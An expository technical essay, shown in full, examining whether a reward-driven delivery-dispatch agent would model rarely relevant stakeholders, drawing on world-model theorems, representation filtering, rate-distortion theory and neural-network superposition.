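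Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, found a similar gap in established systems. They ran each model forward from a starting state and compared the hidden states it predicted with those it computed from the real observations. A perfect model would score 100%. On Cart Pole, the TD-MPC2 agent's model scored 97.4% ten steps ahead when it received the exact physical state, but only 29.6% when it had to learn from images. Agents that learned from images could still earn high rewards.

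To find out how, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed the parts of TD-MPC2 that estimate reward, value and policy, and planned with its predicted hidden states alone. Performance on Cart Pole and a pendulum task fell sharply when the model had learned from images, so the removed parts had been making up for poor predictions. Probes recovered positions well but velocities less well, even though velocities matter for these tasks, so the model had not simply dropped irrelevant information. The researchers present their results as counterexamples to the assumption that success implies an accurate model, not as a rule for all world models.

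### Would a filter remove a bystander?

Some designers filter out irrelevant information explicitly. *TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026) adds a filter to DreamerV3, a system that learns partly by reconstructing its observations. The filter divides each image into an 8 × 8 grid, and a small network learns how much of each square to let through. A penalty encourages the network to let through as little as possible. A second objective trains the system to predict the agent's last action from what remains. The system reconstructs only the filtered image.

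On six simulated movement tasks with constantly changing backgrounds, TaskSense averaged 490 and DreamerV3 averaged 397. With plain backgrounds, TaskSense averaged 708 and DreamerV3 averaged 777. The paper describes the two as matched in this setting, but TaskSense did much worse on one of the running tasks, scoring 474 to DreamerV3's 724.

In a task with a running cheetah, the filter concentrated on the legs and suppressed the torso, even though the agent's actions move both. This matters for bystanders because it suggests that the filter can suppress things the agent affects. If a scooter wakes a resident and a bedroom light goes on, the light adds little to a prediction of the agent's last action, because the scooter's own movement already reveals it. The filter could therefore block the window. It might still let the window through if a complaint counted toward the reward, but the reward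 affects the filter only indirectly. Islam and Huber acknowledge that their method treats information relevant to control as equivalent to information relevant to the task.

Filters that use criteria other than reward can keep bystanders that a reward-based filter would drop. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (Lamb, Islam et al., 2022) defines information as irrelevant only if it can never interact with the agent, although its opening example is a walker who would be overwhelmed by trying to model every shop, car and person on a city street. That definition would not exclude a resident whom a scooter can wake, whether or not anyone counts complaints. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach, 2026) studies agents that learn to maximize their influence over the environment. Its theorem for merging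 states requires the same outcomes to be available in both, so it does not apply to a street where the agent can wake someone and a street where everyone is already awake.

Filters based on reward keep less information. In *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020) trained a highway driving agent whose representation ignored clouds, weather and the time of day. That was an early success for this approach, but a dispatch agent that did the same could not tell noon from midnight. In *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) define the necessary information as the direct causes of the reward and the causes of those causes one step earlier. Suppose exhausted couriers quit, a shortage of couriers slows deliveries, and slow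 deliveries lower the ratings that serve as the reward. Delivery time and the number of couriers meet the definition, but exhaustion is one step too far back. The method only approximates this definition, so the network might still keep information about exhaustion.

| What the model keeps | Resident whose complaints count | Resident whose complaints do not count |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever changes the value of a chosen policy | Kept, unless the effect is within the tolerance | May disappear |
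| Causes of the reward, up to one step back | Kept | May disappear |
| Whatever the agent can affect | Kept | Kept |
| Parts of the image that help predict the agent's action | Uncertain | Probably filtered out |

### Why a model may keep what it does not need

An agent that can drop information without losing reward does not necessarily drop it. The true model is always value equivalent to itself, so a model that describes every stakeholder in detail satisfies value equivalence just as well as one that merges them. Any reason to prefer the simpler model has to come from something else, such as limited capacity or a penalty on what the model stores.

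Many models also have training objectives that favor keeping information. Lamb and colleagues give the example of a divided highway, where a network that learns to reconstruct images will distinguish every arrangement of cars on the far side of the barrier, even though those cars can never affect the agent. A dispatch agent that learned to reconstruct street video could similarly retain information about lit windows and people on the sidewalk, even if this earned it no reward.

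Dropping information can even hurt performance. Wang and colleagues trained one network without the six irrelevant numbers, and it reached the goal only 4% of the time, compared with 75% for a network that learned to predict all twelve equally well. The first network's errors on the relevant numbers were small on average, but it drifted into states unlike those in its training data when it simulated several steps. The second premise holds for an ideal model that the planner reads correctly, but a learned model may depend on details the task does not require.

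Training a model to reconstruct its observations does not reliably make it represent bystanders, though. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, added a network to MuZero that learned to redraw observations from its hidden states. The addition had little overall effect on how well the agents played. The network redrew Go boards accurately, but in Atari games it often blurred or lost small moving objects, including the ball in Breakout, on which the player's score depends. The hidden state may still have contained the ball in a form that the network could not redraw. Still, an objective that counts errors across a whole image gives little weight to an object that covers only a few pixels. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, argues more generally that a state can be good enough to predict observations and still lack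 distinctions that matter for choosing actions.

Reconstruction is also limited to what the agent observes. None of the DoorDash system's inputs describes residents, so a model could reproduce every input perfectly without containing any information about who is asleep.

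## What a capable agent is proved to model

The third premise is that an agent can be broadly competent without accurate knowledge of rare events. Several theorems show that capable agents must contain accurate models of their environments, which appears to contradict this premise. The dispatch agent's environment includes residents, but whether the agent needs to model them depends on what it is good at.

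### An old theorem and its repair

In 1970, Conant and Ashby published a theorem under the title "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System". A regulator is anything that controls a system, as a thermostat does. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, explains that the proof establishes much less than the title claims. It shows only that the best regulator, if it contains no needless randomness, always responds to the same state in the same way. A regulator that responds identically to every state can meet this condition, though few people would call it a model.

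In Wentworth's repaired version, the agent first receives some data and stores a summary of them. It then receives more information, which determines its task, and has to act as well as possible. Suppose the possible tasks are so varied that any difference in what the early data imply about the system would change the best action in at least one task. The smallest summary that still allows the best action must then contain everything those data imply about the system.

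For example, the dispatch agent might see which windows are dark at 11 p.m. and learn its task at midnight. If one possible task is to deliver without waking anyone, the summary has to include which windows were dark. If every possible task is about speed and the windows don't affect it, the smallest summary leaves them out, though an agent with spare storage could still keep them.

### Robustness to change

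In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) study an agent that makes one decision and receives a utility, which serves as its reward. The environment is a causal model, which consists of a diagram of which variables affect which and the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. An intervention changes a variable from outside, for example by fixing its value. The agent knows which intervention is in force and must do well under a large set of them, including some that hide observations from it.

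Their Theorem 1 covers agents that act optimally under all these interventions. In almost all environments, such an agent's choices are enough to reconstruct the causal diagram and the probabilities for every ancestor of the utility, meaning every variable that affects the utility directly or through other variables.

The proof uses the points where the agent changes its decision. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, illustrates this with a choice between two medical treatments, and the same method works for the choice between riding and walking. As before, riding earns 5 points, minus 5 if it leads to a counted complaint, and walking earns 4.9. Suppose the agent doesn't know who is asleep, but knows that a share α of residents are. If a ride past a sleeper leads to such a complaint with probability c, riding earns 5 − 5cα on average. The best agent switches to walking when this falls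 below 4.9. An observer who sees the switch at α = 0.2 can solve 5 − 5cα = 4.9 to find that c = 0.1.

This kind of robustness helps rare parties because an agent that does well under every intervention has to be ready for worlds in which those parties are common. In the original example, an agent that ignored residents lost only 0.004 points per delivery because few deliveries passed a sleeper. But one intervention puts everyone to sleep, and an agent that ignores sleepers then loses 0.4 points on every delivery.

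The protection covers only ancestors of the reward. If the firm logs complaints but leaves them out of the reward, riding is best at every value of α and the agent never switches. The theorem then requires no knowledge of residents, however robust the agent is. The protection covers couriers better, because their exhaustion and every step from it to lower ratings are ancestors of the reward. The method of Feng and colleagues could leave out the exhaustion.

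Theorem 2 allows for agents with a small regret, which is the utility an agent loses compared with the best policy. If the agent can lose up to 0.05 points per delivery, it may switch anywhere between α = 0.1 and α = 0.3, and an observer could infer any complaint rate from about 0.07 to 0.2. The error goes to zero as the regret does, but with any regret above zero, the reconstructed diagram may omit weak causal links, so a party with a slight effect on the reward could be missing from it.

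The theorems also assume that the decision does not change the variables that determine the utility. A real dispatch agent violates this assumption when its routes exhaust the couriers. Richens and Everitt expect their results to extend to such cases. They also expect robustness to fewer interventions to imply less complete knowledge.

### Competence at many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) remove the reward and ask what an agent must know to succeed at many goals. Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent sees which one it is in. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other.

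The simplest goal is to reach one of a chosen set of states, or to take a certain action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of n simple goals, where n is its depth. A goal can also have alternatives, such as "either deliver the order and return to the depot, or find another courier", and its depth is then that of its longest alternative.

An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best attainable chance. For example, if δ = 0.1 and the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, the agent must achieve it at least 72% of the time.

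The proof estimates P by giving the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose s is a street at midnight, a is riding through it and s′ is a complaint. The agent must eventually return to the street and ride through it a fixed number of times, say 50. It can succeed in one of two ways:

- take one specified first action, then get at most k complaints in the 50 rides;
- take a different first action, then get more than k complaints.

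The agent's first action commits it to one alternative, which shows which one it treats as more likely. The best choice is "more than k" until k reaches the median number of complaints, and then it becomes "at most k". If the agent switches at 5 complaints in 50 rides, P is about 0.1. An agent with a failure rate above zero may switch a little too early or too late, which makes the estimate less precise.

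Theorem 1 of Richens and colleagues limits the error of an estimate P̂ obtained from the agent's choices:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The error permitted in the agent's model shrinks as the agent handles deeper goals or fails less often. Even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model if its failure rate stays below 1 for deep enough goals. This result seriously challenges the idea that an agent can be competent without knowledge, because it holds regardless of how the agent was built or trained.

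### The numbers for a rare complaint

The bound is much less demanding for rare events. The table uses a failure rate of 0.1.

| Event | P | Permitted error at depth 101 | Error as a share of P | Depth at which the error is half of P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A traffic light is green when the courier arrives | 0.5 | 0.075 | 15% | about 10 |
| A ride past someone known to be asleep leads to a complaint | 0.1 | 0.045 | 45% | about 80 |
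| A resident is asleep when the courier arrives | 0.01 | 0.015 | 148% | about 880 |
| A ride leads to a complaint, if the state does not record who is asleep | 0.001 | 0.0047 | 471% | about 8,900 |

For a complaint with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the permitted error is nearly five times that probability, so an estimate of zero is well within the bound.

The second and fourth rows describe the same complaints. If the state records who is asleep, a complaint after riding past a sleeper has a probability of 0.1, and the agent's choices must reveal that rate much more precisely. This holds however rarely couriers meet sleepers, because a goal can require the agent to keep returning until it has met enough of them. The theorem therefore guarantees more precise knowledge of rare situations than of rare outcomes, provided the state distinguishes those situations.

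A depth of 101 corresponds to 50 rides. With P = 0.001, the chance of no complaints in 50 rides is about 95%, so the best choice is "at most k" for every k, including zero. An agent that treated complaints as impossible would make the same choices, so the procedure would estimate P as 0 in both cases. It would do the same for an optimal agent at any P up to about 1.4%. At least one complaint becomes more likely than none only after 693 rides, a depth of 1,387.

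### What the bound leaves open

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a failure rate above zero or a limited depth may not have to learn some low-probability transitions. This supports the third premise, but a loose bound only leaves open the possibility that the agent has not learned them. It does not show that the agent has not learned them, or even that it could succeed at every goal of that depth without doing so.

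Another goal can expose the agent's mistake at a much smaller depth of 23. Suppose the traffic light is green half the time, independently on each visit. The agent must either get a complaint on its next ride past the bedroom or find the light green 11 times in a row, and its first action again commits it to one alternative. The probability of 11 green lights in a row is 0.5¹¹, or about 0.0005, which is about half the probability of a complaint. An agent that treated complaints as impossible would choose the lights and succeed about half as often as the best agent, which a failure rate of 0.1 does not allow.

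So an agent that was reliable at every goal of depth 23 would need some knowledge of the rare complaint. The theorem can reach this strong conclusion because it assumes competence at every goal, including strange ones about residents. But a delivery firm has little reason to train or test an agent on such goals.

For each transition, the proof uses a much smaller set of goals, all involving that transition, so competence at goals about traffic lights does not substitute for competence at goals about complaints.

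The goals must also take more than one step. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only at goals it must achieve immediately after its first action, we can infer nothing definite about P from its choices. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. If walking is always quieter than riding, an agent trying to avoid a complaint at the next step can always walk, whether riding would lead to complaints 1% or 50% of the time.

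They also tested their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. This suggests that an agent can have useful knowledge without being nearly perfect at its goals. But the error is averaged over all transitions, so it can be low even if the model has a large relative error about one rare outcome.

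### Random choices and hidden residents

The original proof assumes that the agent never chooses at random and always sees the true state. A dispatch agent may choose at random, and it usually can't see who is asleep. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

For agents that choose at random, the result requires a failure rate below 0.5. An agent that tossed a coin between the two alternatives would always have at least half the best chance of success, but its choices would reveal nothing. The new bound, with m attempts and a depth of 2m + 1, is

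√(2P(1 − P)L/m) + 2L/(3m) + 1/m, where L = log(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)).

The last two terms do not shrink when P is small. For the rare complaint, with 50 attempts and δ = 0.1, the permitted error is about 0.037, or 37 times the true probability. Reducing this error to half of P requires a depth of about 23,700.

The same bound holds when the agent cannot see the true state, which seems to mean that an agent must know about residents even if it cannot observe them. Cifuentes explains that this is less surprising than it sounds, because the goals still refer to true states and an agent can achieve them without knowing that it has. In the proof, the agent makes one informed choice at the beginning and can then move at random until it has visited the state often enough.

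The result can change if the goals refer only to what the agent observes. In the extreme case where every state looks the same, an agent can be optimal without knowing any of the true probabilities. For the dispatch agent, "no one wakes up" is a goal about the true state, while "no complaint appears in the log" is a goal about an observation. An agent could be excellent at the second goal without knowing anything about residents who wake up and never complain. Goals about observations are probably more realistic, since firms usually have to train on what they can record.

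Cifuentes also shows that, for agents that do not choose at random, goals with only two alternative sequences are enough to recover a model. One such goal is to either get a complaint on a single ride or complete m rides without one. With P = 0.001, the best agent chooses the complaint-free rides until m reaches about 6,900. If the goals tested use only smaller values of m, the method estimates P as 0, so rare outcomes remain difficult even with these simpler goals.

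### A model that is accurate in places

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) question whether any realistic agent could be reliable at every goal. They consider non-optimal agents that choose deterministically, based only on the current state and the goal. They prove that for any such agent and any failure rate below 1, there is some goal at which the agent does worse than that rate allows.

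The proof has the agent repeat a goal, so that small shortfalls compound. If the agent's chance of achieving some goal is 99% of the best attainable, its chance of achieving it 11 times in a row, returning to the start each time, is at most 0.99¹¹, or about 89.5%, of the best attainable. That is just below the 90% required when δ = 0.1. After 230 repetitions, it is below 10%. Richens and colleagues fix a maximum depth, so this doesn't contradict their result, but their assumption looks unrealistic at the depths that rare events require. To meet a failure rate of 0.1 on a goal with 4,440 repetitions, an agent could fall short of the best by only about 0.002% each time.

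Lu and colleagues therefore certify transitions one at a time. For a chosen transition, they ask the agent to make it happen either exactly r times or exactly r + 1 times in m attempts, and they repeat this for different values of r. The agent's choices imply a range for P. If the true P, which the tester must know from a simulator or from other data, lies in this range, the transition passes. The estimate's error is then at most

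1/(2(m + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ).

This allows an agent to know one street well and the next poorly. With 50 attempts and δ = 0.1, the permitted error for an event with P = 0.5 falls from 0.075 under the earlier theorem to 0.044, but for the rare complaint it rises from 0.0047 to 0.012. An agent that acted as if complaints had a one-in-a-million chance would make the same choices as one that used the correct rate, so it would also pass. At this depth, a certificate shows that the agent treats complaints as rare, but not that it knows their rate.

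The main experiments used a small grid world and sampled transitions with probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, so they did not test events this rare. At δ = 0.1, 46% of these transitions passed with n = 25 and 29% passed with n = 100. A larger maze had a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at uncertified ones. The agent reached the key and the door by nearly optimal routes, so anyone who tested it only on those would have thought it knew the maze well. But it often got stuck in loops when its task was to write on the paper.

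Their Theorem 3.3 concerns goals at which the agent performs poorly, and describes an incorrect model of the world in which the same behavior would look competent. Suppose the best possible agent would always succeed at goals of depth 10, but this agent succeeds less than half the time. A model in which the agent fails only 10% of the time must then be wrong about some transition by more than 0.02. (The proof calculates how wrong such a model must be, but doesn't show in detail that one always exists.) An observer who assumed the agent was competent could therefore infer the wrong model from its behavior.

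This limits what an observer can infer, but it doesn't prove that the agent lacks knowledge. An agent may have an accurate model and still fail because it plans badly. Lu and colleagues make no claim about what the agent knows outside the certified transitions. If the dispatch agent keeps waking people after the firm tells it not to, an observer can't tell from its failures alone whether it has dropped the residents from its model or can't find a quiet route.

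### The competence that protects a rare party

The theorems support the third premise for some kinds of capability and contradict it for others.

| What the agent does well | What the theorems require it to know about residents |
|---|---|
| Earns high reward under familiar conditions | Nothing |
| Earns nearly the best reward under all the interventions, with complaints counted | How sleep affects complaints, unless the link is too weak |
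| Earns nearly the best reward under all the interventions, with complaints not counted | Nothing |
| Achieves many long goals, none of which depends on residents | Nothing |
| Achieves long goals that depend on whether residents wake up | How likely a ride is to wake them, with more precision for deeper goals |

An agent has to model a stakeholder who rarely affects its reward if it must succeed at goals that depend on that stakeholder, or if it must cope with conditions in which that stakeholder affects its reward more often. Becoming more capable in other ways need not lead the agent to model that stakeholder. For example, a dispatch agent could learn to handle snow, strikes and ten new cities without learning anything about who is asleep.

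A general-purpose assistant has more reason than a dispatch agent to model the neighbors, since some of its users will ask how to avoid waking them. But an agent can have a high average success rate and still fail at the few tasks that concern a particular party. If those tasks make up one in 10,000, failing all of them lowers the average by at most 0.01 percentage points. The theorems require competence under every intervention, at every goal up to some depth, or at a set of goals about the transition in question, so they don't show that an agent with a good average knows every transition.

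These results also concern knowledge that an observer can recover from the agent's choices. Levine notes that the causal theorem does not establish how, or whether, the agent represents the model internally. An agent with this knowledge also need not be considerate. The either-or goals require it to be as ready to get more than k complaints as to get at most k, so an agent that passes could use what it knows to wake people up.

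## How limited capacity is shared among features

According to the fourth premise, limited capacity gives an agent a reason to forget residents, because information about them takes up space that could hold information that earns more reward. This fairly describes how an ideal agent would divide its space, but it can overstate how much capacity is needed to keep track of parties who rarely affect reward, because a neural network can store several rarely active features in the same dimension.

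### Dividing a budget of bits

Rate-distortion theory is the mathematics of describing something with fewer bits than an exact description would need. Let X be the thing to describe, Z the description, and d(X, Z) the distortion, which measures the harm from using Z in place of X. The rate-distortion function is

R(D) = min I(X; Z) over all descriptions with E[d(X, Z)] ≤ D

Here I(X; Z), the mutual information, is the number of bits that Z carries about X. R(D) is the smallest number of bits needed to keep the average distortion at or below D.

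Suppose the dispatch agent tracks three independent quantities with Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions: how impatient the customer is, how tired the courier is and how lightly the residents are sleeping. The distortion for each quantity is the squared error multiplied by how much such an error reduces reward. With this weighting, the variances are 1.0 for customers, 0.25 for couriers and 0.01 for residents. An agent with no information can only guess the averages, so its initial distortions equal these variances.

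Each bit used to encode a Gaussian quantity cuts its squared error to a quarter, so a bit helps most where the remaining error is largest. The first bit goes to customers and lowers their error from 1.0 to 0.25, the same as the couriers' error. Customers and couriers then share further bits equally until both errors reach 0.01. That takes ½ log₂(0.25/0.01) = 2.32 bits each, so residents get nothing until the total exceeds 1 + 2 × 2.32 = 5.64 bits.

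This method of allocation is known as reverse water-filling. In general, a component with variance σᵢ² gets

Rᵢ = max(0, ½ log₂(σᵢ²/θ))

where θ is the "water level", the error that remains in every component that gets bits. A component whose variance is below θ gets none.

| Total bits | θ | Customers | Couriers | Residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.64 | 0.04 | 2.32 | 1.32 | 0 |
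| 5.64 | 0.01 | 3.32 | 2.32 | 0 |
| 8.64 | 0.0025 | 4.32 | 3.32 | 1.00 |

At 3.64 bits, the agent knows nothing about residents, yet its error about them (0.01) is smaller than its error about customers or couriers (0.04 each), because errors are scaled by their effect on reward. If the firm stopped counting complaints, the residents' variance on this scale would be zero, and the agent would allocate no bits to them however much capacity it had.

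The example treats residents as a quantity that always varies a little, but on most deliveries the agent passes nobody who is asleep. Whether it is passing a sleeping resident is a yes-or-no fact that is rarely true, and such facts take few bits to store on average. A fact that is true half the time needs 1 bit, while one true 1% of the time needs 0.08 bits. Suppose the agent loses one point whenever the fact is true and the agent doesn't know it. Knowing the fact is then worth 0.5 points per bit at a frequency of 50%, 0.12 at 1%, and 0.09 at 0.1%. Making a fact 500 times rarer therefore cuts its value per delivery by a factor of 500, but its value per bit by a factor of less than six.

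A code saves bits this way only if it uses almost none on ordinary deliveries, like a logbook that records only exceptions. A network layer has the same number of dimensions for every input, so it has to save space differently.

### A bounded agent that chooses what to model

Arumugam and Van Roy apply rate-distortion theory to reinforcement learning in *Deciding What to Model*. In their version, X is the true environment and Z is a simpler one the agent tries to learn instead. The distortion is the largest squared difference between the two environments' Bellman updates, over all states and over the chosen policies and value functions. A distortion of zero means exact value equivalence.

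The agent begins with beliefs about what the environment might be. In each episode, it does the following:

1. It finds the compression that keeps the fewest bits while holding the expected distortion to at most D.
2. It draws one possible environment from its beliefs and simplifies it with this compression.
3. It follows the policy that would be best in the simplified environment, and updates its beliefs from what happens.

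Over K episodes of H steps, the expected reward that the agent loses compared with the best policy is at most

√(Γ̄ K R(D)) + 2KH√D

The first term is the loss from learning, which falls when the agent simplifies more because it has fewer bits to learn. The second is the loss from planning with a simplified model, which rises with D. The proof assumes that the squared loss per unit of information gained has an upper bound, Γ̄. One can instead fix the agent's capacity at R bits and look for the model with the least distortion.

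Arumugam and Van Roy illustrate the method with an agent that faces N processes at once, where the reward from the nth is at most 1/n. A bounded agent can learn the first few and ignore the others, whose contributions they describe as negligible. But the ignored contributions may be large in total. Processes 101 to 1,000 could add up to 2.3, more than twice the maximum from the first process. Likewise, a city may have thousands of streets that are each too minor to model but whose residents have a large combined effect on the reward.

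Like the tolerance for merging states, this distortion depends on the worst state, not the average. With the 5-point penalty, a model that treats sleepers as awake overestimates the reward for riding past one by 0.5 points. Its distortion is therefore at least 0.25, whether couriers pass a sleeper once in 100 deliveries or once in a million. An agent of this kind would stop modeling residents if their effect on reward were small, but not merely because encounters with them were rare.

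### Storing two facts in one dimension

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied how small networks divide their space. The input is a list of n features. Each feature xᵢ is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Each also has an importance Iᵢ. The network compresses the features into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to recover them:

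h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction in which the network stores feature i, and b is a list of adjustable offsets. Training minimizes the sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′)² over features and inputs.

Importance here means only the weight given to a feature's errors, separate from how often the feature occurs. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses the word more broadly to mean how much a feature helps reduce the loss, which reflects its frequency, predictiveness and relevance to the task.

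A feature can end up with a dimension of its own, a share of a dimension, or nothing. In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues compressed five features of different importance into two dimensions. When every feature was always active, the two most important each got a dimension and the network ignored the other three. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, the network stored four features as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

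To see why opposite directions work, suppose one number, h, is positive when a resident is asleep and negative when the customer's elevator is broken. If only one of these is true, ReLU removes the false signal for the other. If both are true, the two signals partly or wholly cancel. But if the two conditions are independent and each is true 1% of the time, both are true only 0.01% of the time.

This sharing can still hide a stakeholder in some situations. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives the example of three features stored in a plane at 120° to one another. The network recovers each feature perfectly when it occurs alone. But when all three are equally active, their directions add up to zero, and the network cannot distinguish this from no features being active.

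### Equal marginal benefits

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity that a feature receives as

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

The sum includes feature i itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. Two features pointing in opposite directions have ½ each, the features in a regular pentagon have ⅖ each, and a feature that the network ignores has 0. The capacities add up to at most the number of dimensions.

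In the best allocation, all features that share dimensions have the same marginal benefit, λ, which is how much the loss would fall per unit of extra capacity. A feature gets a full dimension if its marginal benefit stays at or above λ all the way up to a full dimension, and gets no capacity if its marginal benefit is below λ from the start. This is the same principle as reverse water-filling, except that no feature can use more than one dimension.

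Sharing is worthwhile only if capacity has diminishing returns. Scherlis and colleagues analyze a network that has to compute a weighted sum of squares, Σ vᵢxᵢ², with too few neurons. Whether features share capacity depends on their kurtosis k, which is high for quantities that are usually near zero and occasionally large. As Shi and colleagues summarize the result, features of intermediate importance can get part of a dimension if the kurtosis is above 3, the value for a Gaussian. Below 3, each feature gets a full dimension or none. Intermediate importance here means a vᵢ between 2λ/(k − 1) and λ.

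For a feature that is active with probability p and, when active, takes values uniformly distributed around zero, k = 1.8/p, so sharing is possible when p is below 0.6. The table applies the paper's formulas to 100 features, 99 of them equally important. The network ignores the hundredth if its importance relative to the others is at or below the value shown.

| How often each feature is active | Kurtosis | Threshold with 10 dimensions | Threshold with 50 dimensions |
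|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 | 97% | 87% |
| 5% | 36 | 38% | 11% |
| 1% | 180 | 10% | 2% |

If all features are rare, even an unimportant stakeholder can get some capacity. But the model keeps each feature's variance fixed, so a rarer feature takes larger values when it occurs. It is therefore more like the complaint that deducts 1,000 points than the one that deducts 5. Also, the 100 features in the table are all equally rare, whereas the dispatch agent gets a star rating for every delivery and a complaint for only one in 1,000.

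### When only one feature is rare

A short calculation shows what changes when features differ in frequency. Suppose one dimension already stores a fact that is active with probability q and has importance Iₒ. A resident's sleep is active with probability p and has importance Iₛ, and the two are independent. If the network stores sleep in the opposite direction, and the offsets b are zero, the expected loss falls by

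p × [Iₛ/3 − q(Iₛ + Iₒ)/6]

The 1/3 is the average squared error from ignoring an active feature. The 1/6 is the average squared error in each feature when both are active.

Because p multiplies the whole expression, the rarity of sleep cannot change whether storing it is worthwhile. Rarity reduces the benefit and the frequency of collisions in the same proportion. Whether storing sleep helps depends on how often the other fact is active (q) and how important that fact is. If both facts are equally important, storing sleep helps whenever q is below 1. If the other fact is 100 times as important, storing sleep helps only when q is below about 2%.

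Rarity matters again when features compete for the same dimension. The gain from representing a feature is proportional to p, how often it occurs, so if two features are equally important, representing the more frequent one reduces the loss more.

How often a feature is active also matters when the network has no free opposite direction. Elhage and colleagues stored five equally important features in two dimensions, each active 5% of the time, and the network arranged them as a pentagon. As they made one feature rarer, the others at first moved closer to it. When it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the best solution was to drop it and store the other four as two opposite pairs.

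This probably happens because neighboring directions in a pentagon partly overlap, so a common feature produces a false signal for the rare one even when the rare one is absent. The error from these false signals depends on how often the common features are active, so making one feature rarer reduces the benefit of storing it but not this error.

These models had only five features. Training often settled on a worse arrangement, so the researchers fitted each model several times and kept the best. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, found a similar order of priority in toy models with 10,000 features. When they made some features more frequent than others, those features were more likely to get a direction. As they widened the network, it represented more features, adding them roughly from the most to the least frequent.

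Still, networks often keep less frequent features but store them differently. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) examined a network with 800 dimensions trained on words from real text. The network stored the 522 most frequent words in a way that used correlations between words, so some of the overlap between their representations helped recover them. It stored another 4,073 words in a way that depended more on filtering out interference.

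### Facts that occur together

The calculation assumes that the facts are independent, but people are much more likely to be asleep late at night. Elhage and colleagues tested networks that had two dimensions to represent three pairs of features. The two features in a pair were always active at the same time, but at unrelated strengths. When each pair was active in no more than about 5% of inputs, the network represented all six features separately. As the pairs became more common, it began to merge the two features within a pair, and by about 25% it had done this for all three pairs.

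When two features merge, the network stores their sum and loses the difference between them. In a model of stakeholders, this is coarsening. A dispatch agent that merged "late at night" with "people asleep" would have one feature for both, so it could not recognize a night-shift worker asleep at noon. Rarity helps here, because the network kept distinctions between rare features that it lost between common ones.

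### Losing a place without paying less

A dropped party need not have been worth less than the parties that remain, despite what one might infer from the fourth premise. Guo and colleagues first gave all their features the same frequency and importance. Narrow networks still gave some features clear directions and others almost none. Storing some features well and ignoring the rest produced a lower loss than storing them all badly.

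How a loss function treats large errors can affect this choice. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim in which a network with 50 neurons had to compute a simple function of each of 100 equally frequent features. When trained on squared error, the network computed the function for half of the features and ignored the rest. When the researchers raised the errors to a higher power, which penalizes large errors more heavily, the network spread its errors almost evenly across the features. The network had to compute new outputs, not just store features, so this result does not contradict the toy models in which squared error leads to sharing.

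Training methods can also use up capacity. Dropout, for example, randomly switches off units during training so that a network does not depend too much on any one of them. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) tested dropout on networks with 16 to 128 hidden units that learned three small logic tasks. Dropout reduced the estimated number of features by up to 50%, most sharply in the narrow networks. Bereska and colleagues suggest that each feature needs backup copies to survive dropout, which leaves less room for others, so the network prunes the less essential ones.

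Their measurements do not identify which features disappeared. To count features, they trained a second network to split the activations into many candidate features, calculated each candidate's share of the total activation, and took e^H, where H is the entropy of these shares. This gives common features more weight than rare ones. If 100 equally active features shared a network with one that accounted for 0.1% of the activation, the count would be 100.3, and losing the rare feature would lower it only to 100. The measure is useful for studying a network's overall use of capacity, but it would barely change if the network stopped representing a stakeholder who rarely affects reward.

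Bereska and colleagues also examined adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs altered to mislead it. With this training, single-layer networks that classified handwritten digits lost features if they had 8 hidden units and gained features if they had 512. So a new demand on a network need not displace existing features if the network has spare capacity.

### Whether scale removes the shortage

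In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, every feature got a direction once the network was wide enough. The required width grows roughly as E log(n/E), where n is the total number of features and E is the average number active at once. In the main experiment, n was 10,000 and E was 50.

By this formula, if a firm expands to ten times as many streets and this brings ten times as many features, the required width rises by only about 43%, provided no more features are active during any one delivery. If instead ten times as many features are active at once, the required width rises more than fivefold. Both figures assume that all features are equally frequent. When frequencies differ, a network needs more width to store every feature, and it tends to store the rarest ones last.

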